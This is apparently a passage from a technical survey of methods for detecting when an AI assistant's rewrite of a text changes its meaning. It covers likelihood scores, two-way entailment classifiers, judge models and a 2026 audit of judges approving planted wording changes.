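The altered rewrite scores higher than the faithful one. The probability of the altered word would have to be about 0.00004 for the scores to be equal. Adding up the log probabilities without dividing by 40 gives the same order, with −7.1 for the altered rewrite and −14.3 for the faithful one.

Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of giving important words more weight, including ignoring very common words and favouring rare ones, but none did better than equal weights.

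The score could instead be the lowest token probability. This easily separates the invented pair, with 0.05 against 0.7, but token probabilities in real faithful rewrites are less uniform. A token can have a low probability because it contradicts the source or because many other words would fit equally well. If twenty openings suit a formal email equally, their probabilities can't average more than 0.05. Rewrite A begins "My inclination would be", and "inclination" could easily be less likely than a wrong number elsewhere.

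Longer texts set off more false alarms. Suppose a rewrite is flagged if any token's probability falls below a threshold, and each token of a faithful rewrite has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A faithful 40-token rewrite would then be flagged 33% of the time and a faithful 300-token email 95% of the time. A developer would have to lower the threshold for longer texts and would miss more altered words.

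Averaging over a short window reduces dilution but doesn't distinguish the two causes of a low score. In a window of five tokens, the altered word and four neighbours at 0.9 average −0.68, clearly below −0.36, but by twelve tokens the difference has gone. "Inclination" at 0.05 would lower the average as much as "before" at 0.05. Dividing each token's probability by that of the most probable token might help. An opening with twenty equally likely words would get a ratio of 1, while "before", at 0.01 against 0.85 for "only", would get 0.012. This suggestion is untested, and it would still penalise an unusual synonym wherever another word is much more probable.

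A developer can at least check whether a score falls because of the words that changed the meaning. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those tokens. To test a flag this way, a developer could compare a faithful rewrite with a copy in which one changed word alters the meaning. If most of the drop in score came from other words, it would reflect something like awkward phrasing after the change.

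### The probability of "yes"

ParaPLUIE avoids averaging over the rewrite altogether. Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, put both texts into a prompt that asks whether they mean the same thing, then compare the probabilities of two possible next tokens:

ParaPLUIE = log [ p("yes" | prompt) / p("no" | prompt) ]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the score is the log of their ratio, log 8, or about 2.1. A positive score favours "yes", so zero is a natural threshold. The main difference from an ordinary judge model is that the model doesn't write a verdict. Both answers must be single tokens, because with longer answers, adding up the tokens' log probabilities would favour the shorter one, and Lemesle and colleagues expect that averaging them would push all answers towards similar scores.

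Since the question comes after both complete texts, one changed word can decide the answer however long the rewrite is. Whether it does depends on the model. *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on French sentence pairs that mostly differ in a single word. One pair replaces *boulotté* with *boulonné*, which changes the meaning from children gobbling up cakes to children fastening them with bolts. With a French prompt and a threshold of zero, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 gave the right verdict for 74% of the pairs. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 66%, so the gain is modest. The method also rejected 46% of the true paraphrases, which would be false alarms if it were used to flag changes in meaning.

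The prompt can include the user's instruction. For AI revisions of paragraphs from scientific papers, Lemesle, Jourdan and their co-workers asked whether the revision followed the author's instruction instead of whether it kept the same meaning. Agreement with people's choices between two revisions rose from 52% to 61%, compared with about a third for random choice. But people were choosing the revision they preferred, and a revision can follow the instruction, read well and still change a claim. To flag unwanted changes in meaning, the prompt would need a question about changes that the instruction doesn't allow.

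### Changes that models habitually make

A token's probability reflects how likely a model is to write it, and models may have habits that change the meaning. If they usually drop "I think" when asked for formality, a rewrite without it will still score as likely. This is an inference from how the scores work, and it is the most serious doubt about using them to flag changes in meaning.

In the extreme case, an assistant uses the same model to write a rewrite and to score it under the user's original instruction. If the assistant always picks the most probable token, even the words that change the meaning are made of tokens the model rated most probable. There is then no particular reason to expect those words to score lower than the rest.

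In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make a general version of this argument. A metric that scores an output from the source alone is equivalent to a model that generates outputs, so the best-scoring text is the one that model would produce. They used Prism-src's translation model to search for high-scoring translations of a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a mighty *Kater*, which means both "hangover" and "tomcat". The model's translation, which said the man had "only one powerful cat", scored higher (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6). Across translation systems, Prism-src scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with similarity to the model's own highest-scoring translations.

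Models also give higher scores to text from their own family. He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 to summarise news, then used each model to score all four models' summaries against the articles. Each gave its own summaries the highest score. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, found the same tendency across 20 likelihood-based scorers. It was strongest when they scored summaries against the source alone, with no human reference, which is also how a flag would have to score a rewrite. Some scorers also gave higher scores to longer summaries.

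These studies show that likelihood scores reward familiar writing. They don't show that the scores miss habitual errors while catching equally serious but unusual ones. The closest to a direct test are the 2025 ParaPLUIE experiments, which included 578 sentence pairs in which Mistral or Llama 2 wrote the second sentence. Human raters judged that 121 of these pairs were not paraphrases. In one of the 121, the source compares a day's light trading with "already thin" volume the day before, and the rewrite omits that the earlier volume was thin.

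With no examples in the prompt, the 121 altered pairs had an average score of 16.4, which corresponds to a "yes" about 14 million times as probable as a "no". Adding six worked examples lowered the average to 4.1, but it should have been negative. The published precision and recall for that prompt imply that just over 80 of the 121 pairs passed as paraphrases. With the same prompt, only about 5 of 100 altered pairs written by a person passed. Lemesle and colleagues suspect that the generating and scoring models share the same flaws. Mistral, the scorer, had also written many of the pairs.

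One weakness of this comparison is that the human author designed the changes in the handwritten pairs to be obvious to people, while most of the model-written pairs had a single rater and may have contained subtler or more debatable changes. A direct test would insert the same changes into human-written and model-written rewrites, or match common model errors with rare ones that people consider equally serious, and then compare the scores.

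However, Deutsch and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Agrawal and others that found no sign of this bias harming Prism-src's rankings of translation systems. That is limited reassurance about flagging a single email, but Deutsch and colleagues also accept using such metrics to find translations that may need correction, which is a similar task. The scores are probably better at catching accidental errors, such as a wrong number that few models would write, than at catching a change that many models make.

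Scoring with a different model family from the assistant's should reduce the problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote of several models unrelated to the system under test. Neither method will remove tendencies that the families share. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, T5 scorers trained on one set of news summaries gave higher scores to BART models trained on the same set than to T5 models without that training. Similar training data can therefore matter more than a shared family.

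### Access to the probabilities

To compute an average log probability, a developer needs the probability of every token in a text that the scoring model didn't write. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface may return probabilities for just the few most likely next tokens, or none at all. In 2023, Liu and colleagues could still score summaries with a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, but a flag that relies on such access stops working if the company withdraws it. ParaPLUIE needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

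The usual solution is to score with a model whose weights are free to download. *Metric Card for ParaPLUIE* lists several, including Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and warns that the model behind the metric limits it. If the assistant is built on a closed model, this also provides a scorer from another model family. But the scorer may well be weaker than the assistant and give low probabilities to good wording that it wouldn't have produced.

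## Scoring a rewrite by entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier predicts whether a reader who accepts one text must also accept another, rather than averaging over tokens. The result can change when the texts swap places, which is useful because a rewrite can go wrong by claiming more or less than the source.

### Three labels and three probabilities

Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. A model takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for the relation between them. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, describe how they built MultiNLI, a standard training set of 433,000 pairs. They gave people a premise and asked for three hypotheses, one for each label:

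- Entailment: the hypothesis must be true, or appropriate, if the premise is true.
- Contradiction: the hypothesis must be false, or inappropriate, if the premise is true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds.

The classifier is usually a model such as BERT with a small final layer. It processes both texts as one sequence, so unlike a sentence encoder it can compare "before" in one with "after" in the other. The final layer computes a number z for each label, and a function called softmax converts the three numbers into probabilities:

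p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_neutral) + exp(z_contradiction)]

Suppose the model's scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0. The probabilities are then about 0.18, 0.79 and 0.04. This would be a good result with the source as premise and B as hypothesis. Neutral is the correct label because the writer only thinks the advice is probably right, so B's firm version may or may not be true.

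Two texts can contradict each other only if they are about the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) notes that if annotators always assumed two sentences were about the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would, absurdly, contradict one about having a sandwich for lunch. The assumption is nearly always safe for a source and its rewrite.

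The labels reflect what ordinary readers infer, which is looser than logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish three relations called entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" only suggests that others failed, but annotators may still label that as entailment. They call this "entailment by democracy" and object that it provides no standard for correct inference. For flagging changes in meaning, the looser standard is mostly an advantage, since an email's recipients are ordinary readers too.

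Ordinary readers don't always agree about entailment, though. When Williams and colleagues collected five labels for each test pair, all five matched for only 58% of pairs, and a single label matched the majority 89% of the time. Someone had written each pair to fit a particular label, so subtle rewrites are likely to divide people more.

### Both directions on the four rewrites

In the forward direction the source is the premise and the rewrite is the hypothesis. In the reverse direction they swap.

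| Rewrite | Source entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails source? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | none to speak of |
| B | no | roughly | claim strengthened |
| C | yes | no | condition weakened |
| D | no, contradicts it | no, contradicts it | advice reversed |

A forward check alone would pass C and a reverse check alone would pass B, so a flag needs both.

Which check fails doesn't depend on whether the assistant added or deleted words. B is shorter than the source, but it fails the forward check because deleting a hedge makes the claim stronger. Two edits in Kaliutau's test set, from "often" to "always" and from "some streams" to "all streams", also strengthen the claim and so fail the forward check.

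B only roughly entails the source. Someone who sincerely writes B presumably thinks it, and whatever is definitely advisable is also probably advisable. But "probably" suggests that the writer isn't sure, as "some" suggests "not all", and a reader who counts that suggestion as part of the meaning would say B doesn't entail the source.

C has a similar problem. If the launch must wait for both tests, it must also wait for one, so the source entails C as long as "one" means "at least one". Many readers would take C to mean that one test is enough, which contradicts the source. A classifier trained on such readers' labels might or might not predict entailment in the forward direction. The reverse check is more reliable for catching C, because C doesn't entail the source on either reading.

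D should come out as a contradiction in both directions, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. But models sometimes label only one order a contradiction. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that about a tenth of the contradictions language models identified between mathematical sentences disappeared when the sentences were swapped. A two-way check runs both orders, so a developer can flag a rewrite if either one produces a contradiction.

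### The Mutual Implication Score

The best-known two-way measure in style transfer is the Mutual Implication Score (MIS), which Nikolay Babakov, David Dale and others introduced in 2022. They took a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) already trained on NLI and trained it further on pairs of Quora questions labelled as duplicates or not. The model processes each pair in both orders, and a final layer combines the results into one number between 0 and 1. Two questions can be duplicates without matching in every qualifier, so this training may have made the score more tolerant of small changes than strict two-way entailment is.

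*Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, between MIS and human ratings of formality rewrites. This was among the highest of the many measures in the 2022 comparison. But the rewrites came from the systems of that time, and a measure can correlate well with human ratings overall and still miss a dropped "probably". There is little newer evidence, since Pauli and colleagues didn't include an entailment measure in their 2025 comparison.

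Researchers still use the score. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses it as one of its measures of meaning preservation. *AuthorMix* (2026), a paper on imitating a particular author's style, uses it as a primary one.

Good rewrites average well below 1. According to *ICLEF* (2023), the existing formal rewrites in a standard formality collection average 0.83. In *AuthorMix*, two baselines that barely changed the style averaged 0.79 and 0.81. A developer who set the threshold at 0.9 could flag many faithful rewrites. The averages don't show whether most rewrites score around 0.8 or most score near 1 and a few near 0.

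Babakov and colleagues combined MIS with a separate check on facts. Their 2023 study made the messages of a booking and ordering assistant more informal, and a message with the wrong street number is useless even if the rest is preserved. They listed the names, times and addresses in each source and calculated what share appeared in the rewrite, after converting variants such as "fourteen" and "14" to a common form. They multiplied this share by MIS and by scores for style and fluency, so a missing address lowered the total even if MIS was high. A flag could include the same check with almost no extra work, though it wouldn't help with B or D, which contain no names or figures.

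Keeping the two directions separate also works better for a flag than merging them as MIS does. "This version may claim more than you wrote" and "this version may leave something out" are more useful warnings than a score of 0.6.

### Entailment checks inside a rewriting system

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RewriteLM*, trained a rewriting model at Google with entailment checks in both directions. A low forward score, from original to rewrite, suggested that the rewrite had added something, and a low reverse score suggested that it had lost something. They used the checks first to clean the training data, repairing or discarding examples that failed, and then as part of a reward. A rewrite counted as good only if both scores were at least 0.7 and it passed a test on the amount of editing. If the user had asked for a shorter or longer text, it also had to pass a test on length.

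Compared with training on examples alone, the full method raised the average forward score from 0.93 to 0.96 and the reverse score from 0.79 to 0.87. These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because training a system to score well on entailment tends to raise its scores whether or not its rewrites improve. Babakov and colleagues avoided this problem by using BLEURT to choose among candidate rewrites and reserving MIS for evaluation.

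Shu and colleagues also had five language experts rate content preservation from 0 to 2 on 80 examples. The full method raised the average from 1.78 to 1.84, so some of the improvement was real. But the experts gave ChatGPT only 1.78, even though its entailment scores were nearly the same (0.95 and 0.87).

The entailment scores for rewrites that people had written are more revealing:

| Instruction | Length relative to source | Source entails rewrite | Rewrite entails source |
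|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shorten | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Elaborate | 2.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Make formal or informal | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Texts twice as long as their source have a higher forward score than formality rewrites, which is suspicious. Doubling a text's length almost certainly adds claims that the source doesn't support, so the forward score should be low, while changing a text's formality should add very little. Some of the extra length may be padding, but probably not enough to explain this. The perfect reverse score for texts that lost a fifth of their length is also suspicious, unless the writers cut only redundant words.

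### Longer texts, sentence by sentence

One likely reason is that classifiers learn from pairs of sentences and do badly on whole passages. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier compared a whole four-sentence document with a whole three-sentence summary. It put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

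Their solution was to score every document sentence as a premise against every summary sentence as a hypothesis. These are the entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
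| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages the three to get 0.67. The other version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the values in the column.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, on which guessing scores 50%. With a classifier trained on MultiNLI alone, the simpler version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. Splitting the texts into sentences mattered much less when the training data also included VitaminC, a collection built around small factual edits, which raised the whole-text score to 72.1%. The trained version had the best overall score, 74.4%. That was a clear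 advance in 2021, but a flag with this accuracy would annoy many users.

SummaC checks only whether the source entails the summary, because a summary may leave things out. To check a rewrite, a developer would need a second table, with the rewrite's sentences as premises and the source's as hypotheses. Transposing the first table wouldn't produce it, because the probability that one sentence entails another is a poor guide to the probability of the reverse.

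Averaging over sentences dilutes errors, just as averaging over tokens does. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. Using the lowest sentence score would catch the bad sentence and show the user where to look, but it would produce more false alarms on longer texts, as the lowest token probability does.

Comparing sentence pairs also causes false alarms when the assistant merges sentences. Suppose the source reads "Both tests finish on Friday. We can launch after that." and the rewrite reads "We can launch once both tests finish on Friday." Neither source sentence entails the rewrite by itself, but the two together do. Pronouns cause a similar problem, since "after that" is unclear without the sentence before it.

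AlignScore, from 2023, uses larger pieces of the source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) says the metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text being scored into sentences. It takes each sentence's highest score across the chunks and averages these scores. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses the same procedure with overlapping chunks. Most emails fit in one chunk, so merged sentences and pronouns in the source are less of a problem. But the model behind AlignScore was trained on seven kinds of data, including paraphrase, similarity and search as well as NLI, so a high score may indicate a looser relation than entailment.

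### A stress test on long documents

A good metric should give a faithful text the same score regardless of its wording. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this on summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o edit each summary in seven ways meant to preserve the facts, then scored the original and edited versions with six metrics. Because the documents averaged 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, the researchers used embeddings to find the source passages closest to each summary sentence and scored the sentence against those.

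Here are average scores for the summaries of court judgments. MiniCheck is a newer fact-checking model, and UniEval treats evaluation as a series of questions.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Unrelated source sentence added | "Negated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| SummaC, simple | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
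| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 on the court judgments but by no more than 0.02 on the other two collections. Legal wording may be especially hard to paraphrase, or the classifier may depend more on exact terms in legal text. Adding a sentence copied from the source raised both SummaC scores and AlignScore, because the source fully supports a copied sentence, which raises the average. Copied sentences would likewise raise the score of an assistant's rewrite that copies most of a text and alters one sentence.

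The scores also depend on how much of the source the metric is given. For the same court summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with only the matching source sentences, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.64 with two. For the science fiction stories, the original human-written summaries averaged only 0.18, so a threshold chosen on short texts would flag most of these summaries. Matching should be easier for rewrites, which stay closer to their sources than summaries of whole stories do, but rewrites of long reports could have the same problem.

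Many of the edits in the "negated" column changed the meaning, so the drop in scores should not be treated as a failure to recognise equivalence, as Mujahid and colleagues treat it. They asked GPT-4o for logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but in their own example "Data-driven neural solvers learn from observations" became "Data-driven neural solvers do not learn from observations". Their NLI check marked 54 to 68% of the sentences in these versions as contradicting the original summary, compared with 5% or less for every other kind of edit. They argue that a contradiction in one sentence can disappear in the summary as a whole, which may be true of some of the contradictions but not of the one in their example.

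If many of the negated summaries are wrong, it was appropriate for the MiniCheck and UniEval scores to fall by half or more. AlignScore would then be the worrying case, because its scores hardly changed on two of the three collections, and even rose from 0.18 to 0.20 on the stories. People would have to compare the edited summaries with the sources to determine how much of each drop was justified.

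### Requested changes that break equivalence

Two-way entailment is the wrong requirement for some rewriting instructions. A shortened text leaves out details, so it shouldn't entail the source, and an elaboration adds details that the source doesn't entail. Simplification often replaces a precise term with a looser one, and a review rewritten to be more positive may contradict the original.

A developer could choose the entailment check based on the instruction, using the forward check alone for shortening, the reverse check alone for elaboration, and both for formality. Shu and colleagues instead used a reward that required a score of 0.7 in both directions, even for elaborations at least twice as long as the source. Few such elaborations could meet that requirement under a strict classifier.

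But without the reverse check, some changes in meaning go undetected. If a user asks for a shorter email and gets C, the forward check passes it, even though the user didn't ask for fewer safety tests. The classifier can't distinguish a detail the user is happy to lose from a condition they need. Keeping the reverse check only for source sentences that contain numbers, negations or conditions might partly fix this, but that hasn't been tested.

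### What two-way entailment leaves out

Two texts can entail each other and still make different impressions. "The tests passed, but the schedule slipped" and "The schedule slipped, but the tests passed" report the same facts with the emphasis reversed. "Send me the results" and "Could you send me the results when you have a moment?" differ in politeness, and neither is true or false. The words "or appropriate" in MultiNLI's definitions give annotators some room to label requests, but it is unclear what should count as entailment between them. Ignoring differences in tone is useful when the user has asked for a change of tone, but when they have asked only for corrected grammar, the check can miss a polite request that has become an order.

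Entailment scores are less predictable when a rewrite drops a hint. Under strict entailment, "He has no criminal convictions" is an acceptable rewrite of "He has not been convicted of a crime yet", even though it loses the hint that he may be convicted later. A classifier trained on ordinary readers' labels might reject the rewrite, depending on how its annotators treated similar cases. *Let's CONFER* (2025) tests models on presupposition, a related kind of inference that depends on what speaker and hearer take for granted. For example, "Call me if the test fails again" presupposes an earlier failure, and a rewrite without "again" loses that presupposition.

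### Shortcuts in the training data

Classifiers can also get labels right without comparing the hypothesis with the premise. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 54.3% of MultiNLI pairs, whereas always choosing the most common label gets about 36%. The hypotheses therefore contain clues to their labels. One is negation, which appeared in 39% of newly generated contradictions in MultiNLI's style. The same classifier was right on 41.9% of new pairs written to avoid such clues.

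A classifier that relies on negation as a clue could wrongly flag the faithful rewrite "I don't think we should launch until both safety tests are done" because it contains a negation the source lacks.

Word overlap is a more serious risk, since most rewrites reuse much of the source. If a classifier treats shared words as a sign of entailment, it will tend to pass near-copies like D. Training on MultiNLI does little to prevent this, because it contains few near-copies. Williams and colleagues found that only 1.2% of its hypotheses differ from the premise by one added, replaced or moved word, and 0.9% by a deletion. For emails, the captions in the older SNLI collection are worse training data in another respect, because they rarely contain words of belief and modality, such as "know" and "should".

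Training on near-copies with different labels should help, and VitaminC's effect on SummaC is some evidence that it does. Large language models may also depend less on clues in the hypothesis. When an unrelated theorem replaced the premise in 279 pairs from *Math Natural Language Inference*, four such models correctly labelled nearly every pair neutral.

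## Asking a language model whether the meaning was kept

A developer can tell a judge model what the user asked for and which changes are allowed. For the launch email, the prompt could contain the source, the rewrite, the instruction "make this more formal", and a rule that new wording and a stiffer tone are fine but the advice, its conditions and its firmness must stay the same. Under that rule, A should pass and B, C and D should fail. Including each user's request also means the two users with the soup review can get different verdicts. The judge processes both texts together, as an entailment classifier does, and can give its reasons in words.

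This makes a judge model the natural alternative to similarity, token-probability and entailment scores. On Pauli and colleagues' test set, a 70-billion-parameter judge given the requested style in its prompt agreed with people far better than any other method, but not every judge does so well. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judges of content preservation in English, Hindi and Bengali. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.39 to 0.51, and Llama's at 0.24 to 0.32. For English sentiment, cosine similarity did better than either model, at 0.54.

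### Ways of putting the question

Many researchers ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 5. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-Chat this way to rate rewrites of slide text by Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model. They based the rubric on a study in which people tolerated synonyms and reordering but objected to shifts in facts or implied intent. Phi Silica averaged 4.75 for preserved meaning before extra training and 4.92 after it. Yet before the extra training it had turned a provider's "obligations" into "debts", and afterwards it turned "Old for New" into "Upgrade", which sounds like the opposite. Averages this high hide such errors, and a rating of 4 doesn't show the user which word to check.

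A yes-or-no verdict can flag a rewrite without a threshold, but its strictness depends on the model. Benedict, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *WRAVAL*, compared judges for a writing assistant at Amazon and found that strictness varied considerably even with identical prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated "good morning" and "Hey" as different in meaning, while the older Sonnet 3 was more lenient and closer to what the product team wanted.

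The judge can also list the differences, such as "'probably' removed" or "'both' changed to 'one'". The user can check each item against the two texts in a few seconds and decide whether it matters, so a wrong item does little harm. It is worse if the judge leaves out a difference, because nothing prompts the user to look for it.

A narrower question gives the judge less to interpret. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked only which of two texts conveys its main finding with greater certainty. The prompt labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B" without identifying the original, and the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, chose one of five answers ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two answers favored different texts. They preferred a direct comparison because classifiers that scored each text separately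 gave nearly everything a high certainty score.

They then collected judgements from 129 people on 240 pairs. The judge's rank correlation with the consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person against everyone else. People agreed only weakly about certainty, so doing better than the average person is a low standard. A flag based on this question could warn the user that "this version sounds more certain than yours", which is what they need to know about B. It wouldn't help with C or D, which sound as tentative as the source.

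### Questions answered from both texts

QuestEval, a metric from 2021, compares a source and its rewrite using small factual questions. One model writes questions about one of the texts, another answers them from both, and a score measures how similar each pair of answers is. Questions written from the source can reveal content the rewrite lost, and questions written from the rewrite can reveal content it added.

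Scialom, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification*, adapted the metric to simplified text. The original version compared answers by shared words, so synonyms lowered the score. They compared answers with BERTScore instead. In their example, the source says that the Bolsheviks demolished two of Rostov's principal landmarks in the Soviet years, and names two cathedrals with dates. The simplification keeps the cathedrals but drops the dates and the word "landmarks".

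| Question | Answer from source | Answer from simplification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Bolsheviks demolish St George cathedral? | the Soviet years | Soviet years | 0.89 |
| Who demolished St Alexander Nevsky cathedral? | demolished | destroyed | 0.82 |
| How many of Rostov's main landmarks were demolished? | two | unanswerable | 0.00 |
| What cathedral was demolished in 1908? | Rostov | unanswerable | 0.00 |

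Only the "when" question works as intended. The model answered the "who" question with a verb, and scored high because it made the same mistake both times. The simplification names two cathedrals, so a reader could work out the number, but the model could only copy answers from the text. The question about 1908 is based on a misreading, because that date belongs to the cathedral, which was still standing when the Soviet years began.

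QuestEval's correlation with human ratings of meaning was only 0.22 on simplifications written by people, but none of the other four metrics had a significant correlation. QuestEval's correlation was similar (0.21) on the test set of Pauli and colleagues.

Today's language models should write better questions. *AskQE* (2025), which checks translations, has GPT-4o list the separate facts in the source, then uses an entailment classifier to discard any that the source contradicts. A model then writes the questions. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023), people wrote the comprehension questions and crowd workers answered them from simplified texts, but writing questions by hand for each email is impractical.

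For the launch email, the answer to "How many safety tests must finish before the launch?" would be "two" based on the source and "one" based on C. A user can immediately understand this mismatch. Questions of this kind would miss the change in B, because its facts are the same as the source's. Detecting that change requires a question about the writer's certainty, which a question generator that targets facts is unlikely to produce.

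### The same altered sentence in two settings

Kaliutau's audit, from November 2026, tests whether judges notice changed commitments when the rest of the text has changed too. The sources were 80 passages of 47 to 262 words, each with one planted change. Forty changes were to modality (such as "may" to "will"), 29 to frequency or quantity, and 11 to precision. Four judge models saw each change in three conditions:

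- Bare: the source with only the planted change.
- Rewrite: the changed sentence word for word, with every other sentence reworded by the model Gemma 4 31B.
- Checklist: the same rewrite, with extra instructions for the judge.

With the basic prompt, the judge had to decide whether each candidate kept the meaning of the source and so could count as only a change of style. With the checklist, the judge had to check facts, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims, and reject any candidate that changed the certainty or added or dropped claims, even if the gist was the same.

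Every call included the altered passage and two controls. One control was the source with a heading added, which the judge should accept, and the other explicitly denied the source. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved, out of its usable responses. The last two columns are in percentage points and include only passages with a usable response in both conditions.

| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist | Rise with rewriting | Fall with checklist |
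|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

No judge approved a bare change and then rejected it inside a rewrite. Gemma might have been more lenient towards the rewrites because it had written them, but it was also by far the most lenient judge of the bare changes.

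A judge can notice a change and still approve it, as happened with one passage. The source said that we "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare version because the new word altered the claim. It approved the rewrite, mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but judging the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change of frequency.

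In this case DeepSeek failed because it judged the overall message instead of each commitment, and one altered word may look small when all the other sentences have changed too. The checklist specifies which standard to apply. It is unclear how often judging the overall message explains a false approval. Both the old and the new qualifier appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 explanations for approving altered rewrites, but in only 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61.

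The audit may understate the problem, because the altered sentence was otherwise identical in both texts and so was easy to compare. A real assistant would usually reword the rest of the sentence too.

### How far to trust the checklist

The largest gap in the audit is the lack of faithful rewrites. The only text the judges were supposed to accept was the source with a heading added and every sentence unchanged. A judge that rejected every heavily reworded text would therefore have got a perfect result with the checklist. With the checklist in the prompt, three of the judges accepted every text with an added heading, so they weren't rejecting everything, but this doesn't show how they would treat rewrite A.

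GLM accepted 69 of 77 passages with added headings when it used the checklist, compared with 74 of 78 without it. A strict reader may count a heading as an added claim, but rejecting a tenth of passages whose sentences are all intact is a bad sign for a flag that people would see every day.

The rewrites also contained unplanned changes. A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 had a possible further shift in meaning. Approving such a rewrite is still a mistake, so the high false approval rates stand. But a judge with the checklist may have rejected some passages because of an unplanned change and missed the planted one. In the "always" passage, DeepSeek also cited a second shift. The fall of 24.0 to 76.0 points in false approvals is good evidence that the checklist makes judges stricter with altered rewrites, but weaker evidence that it makes them notice a particular changed word.

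A single annotator selected the changes, and other people might not count all of them as changes in meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether rewrites of scientific claims kept their meaning. The strictest saw a change in 32.7% of cases and the most lenient in 4.7%. Kaliutau tried to choose clear changes, which should reduce such disagreement. Still, one reviewed rewrite said "always" but gave an explicit exception in the next sentence, so it was uncertain how much the claim had changed.

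Missing responses are a smaller problem, because 36 of the 960 planned calls gave no usable verdict and every effect would keep its direction whatever those verdicts had been. They left several comparisons incomplete, though, and only three of the eight (Qwen's two and Gemma's with the checklist) met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance.

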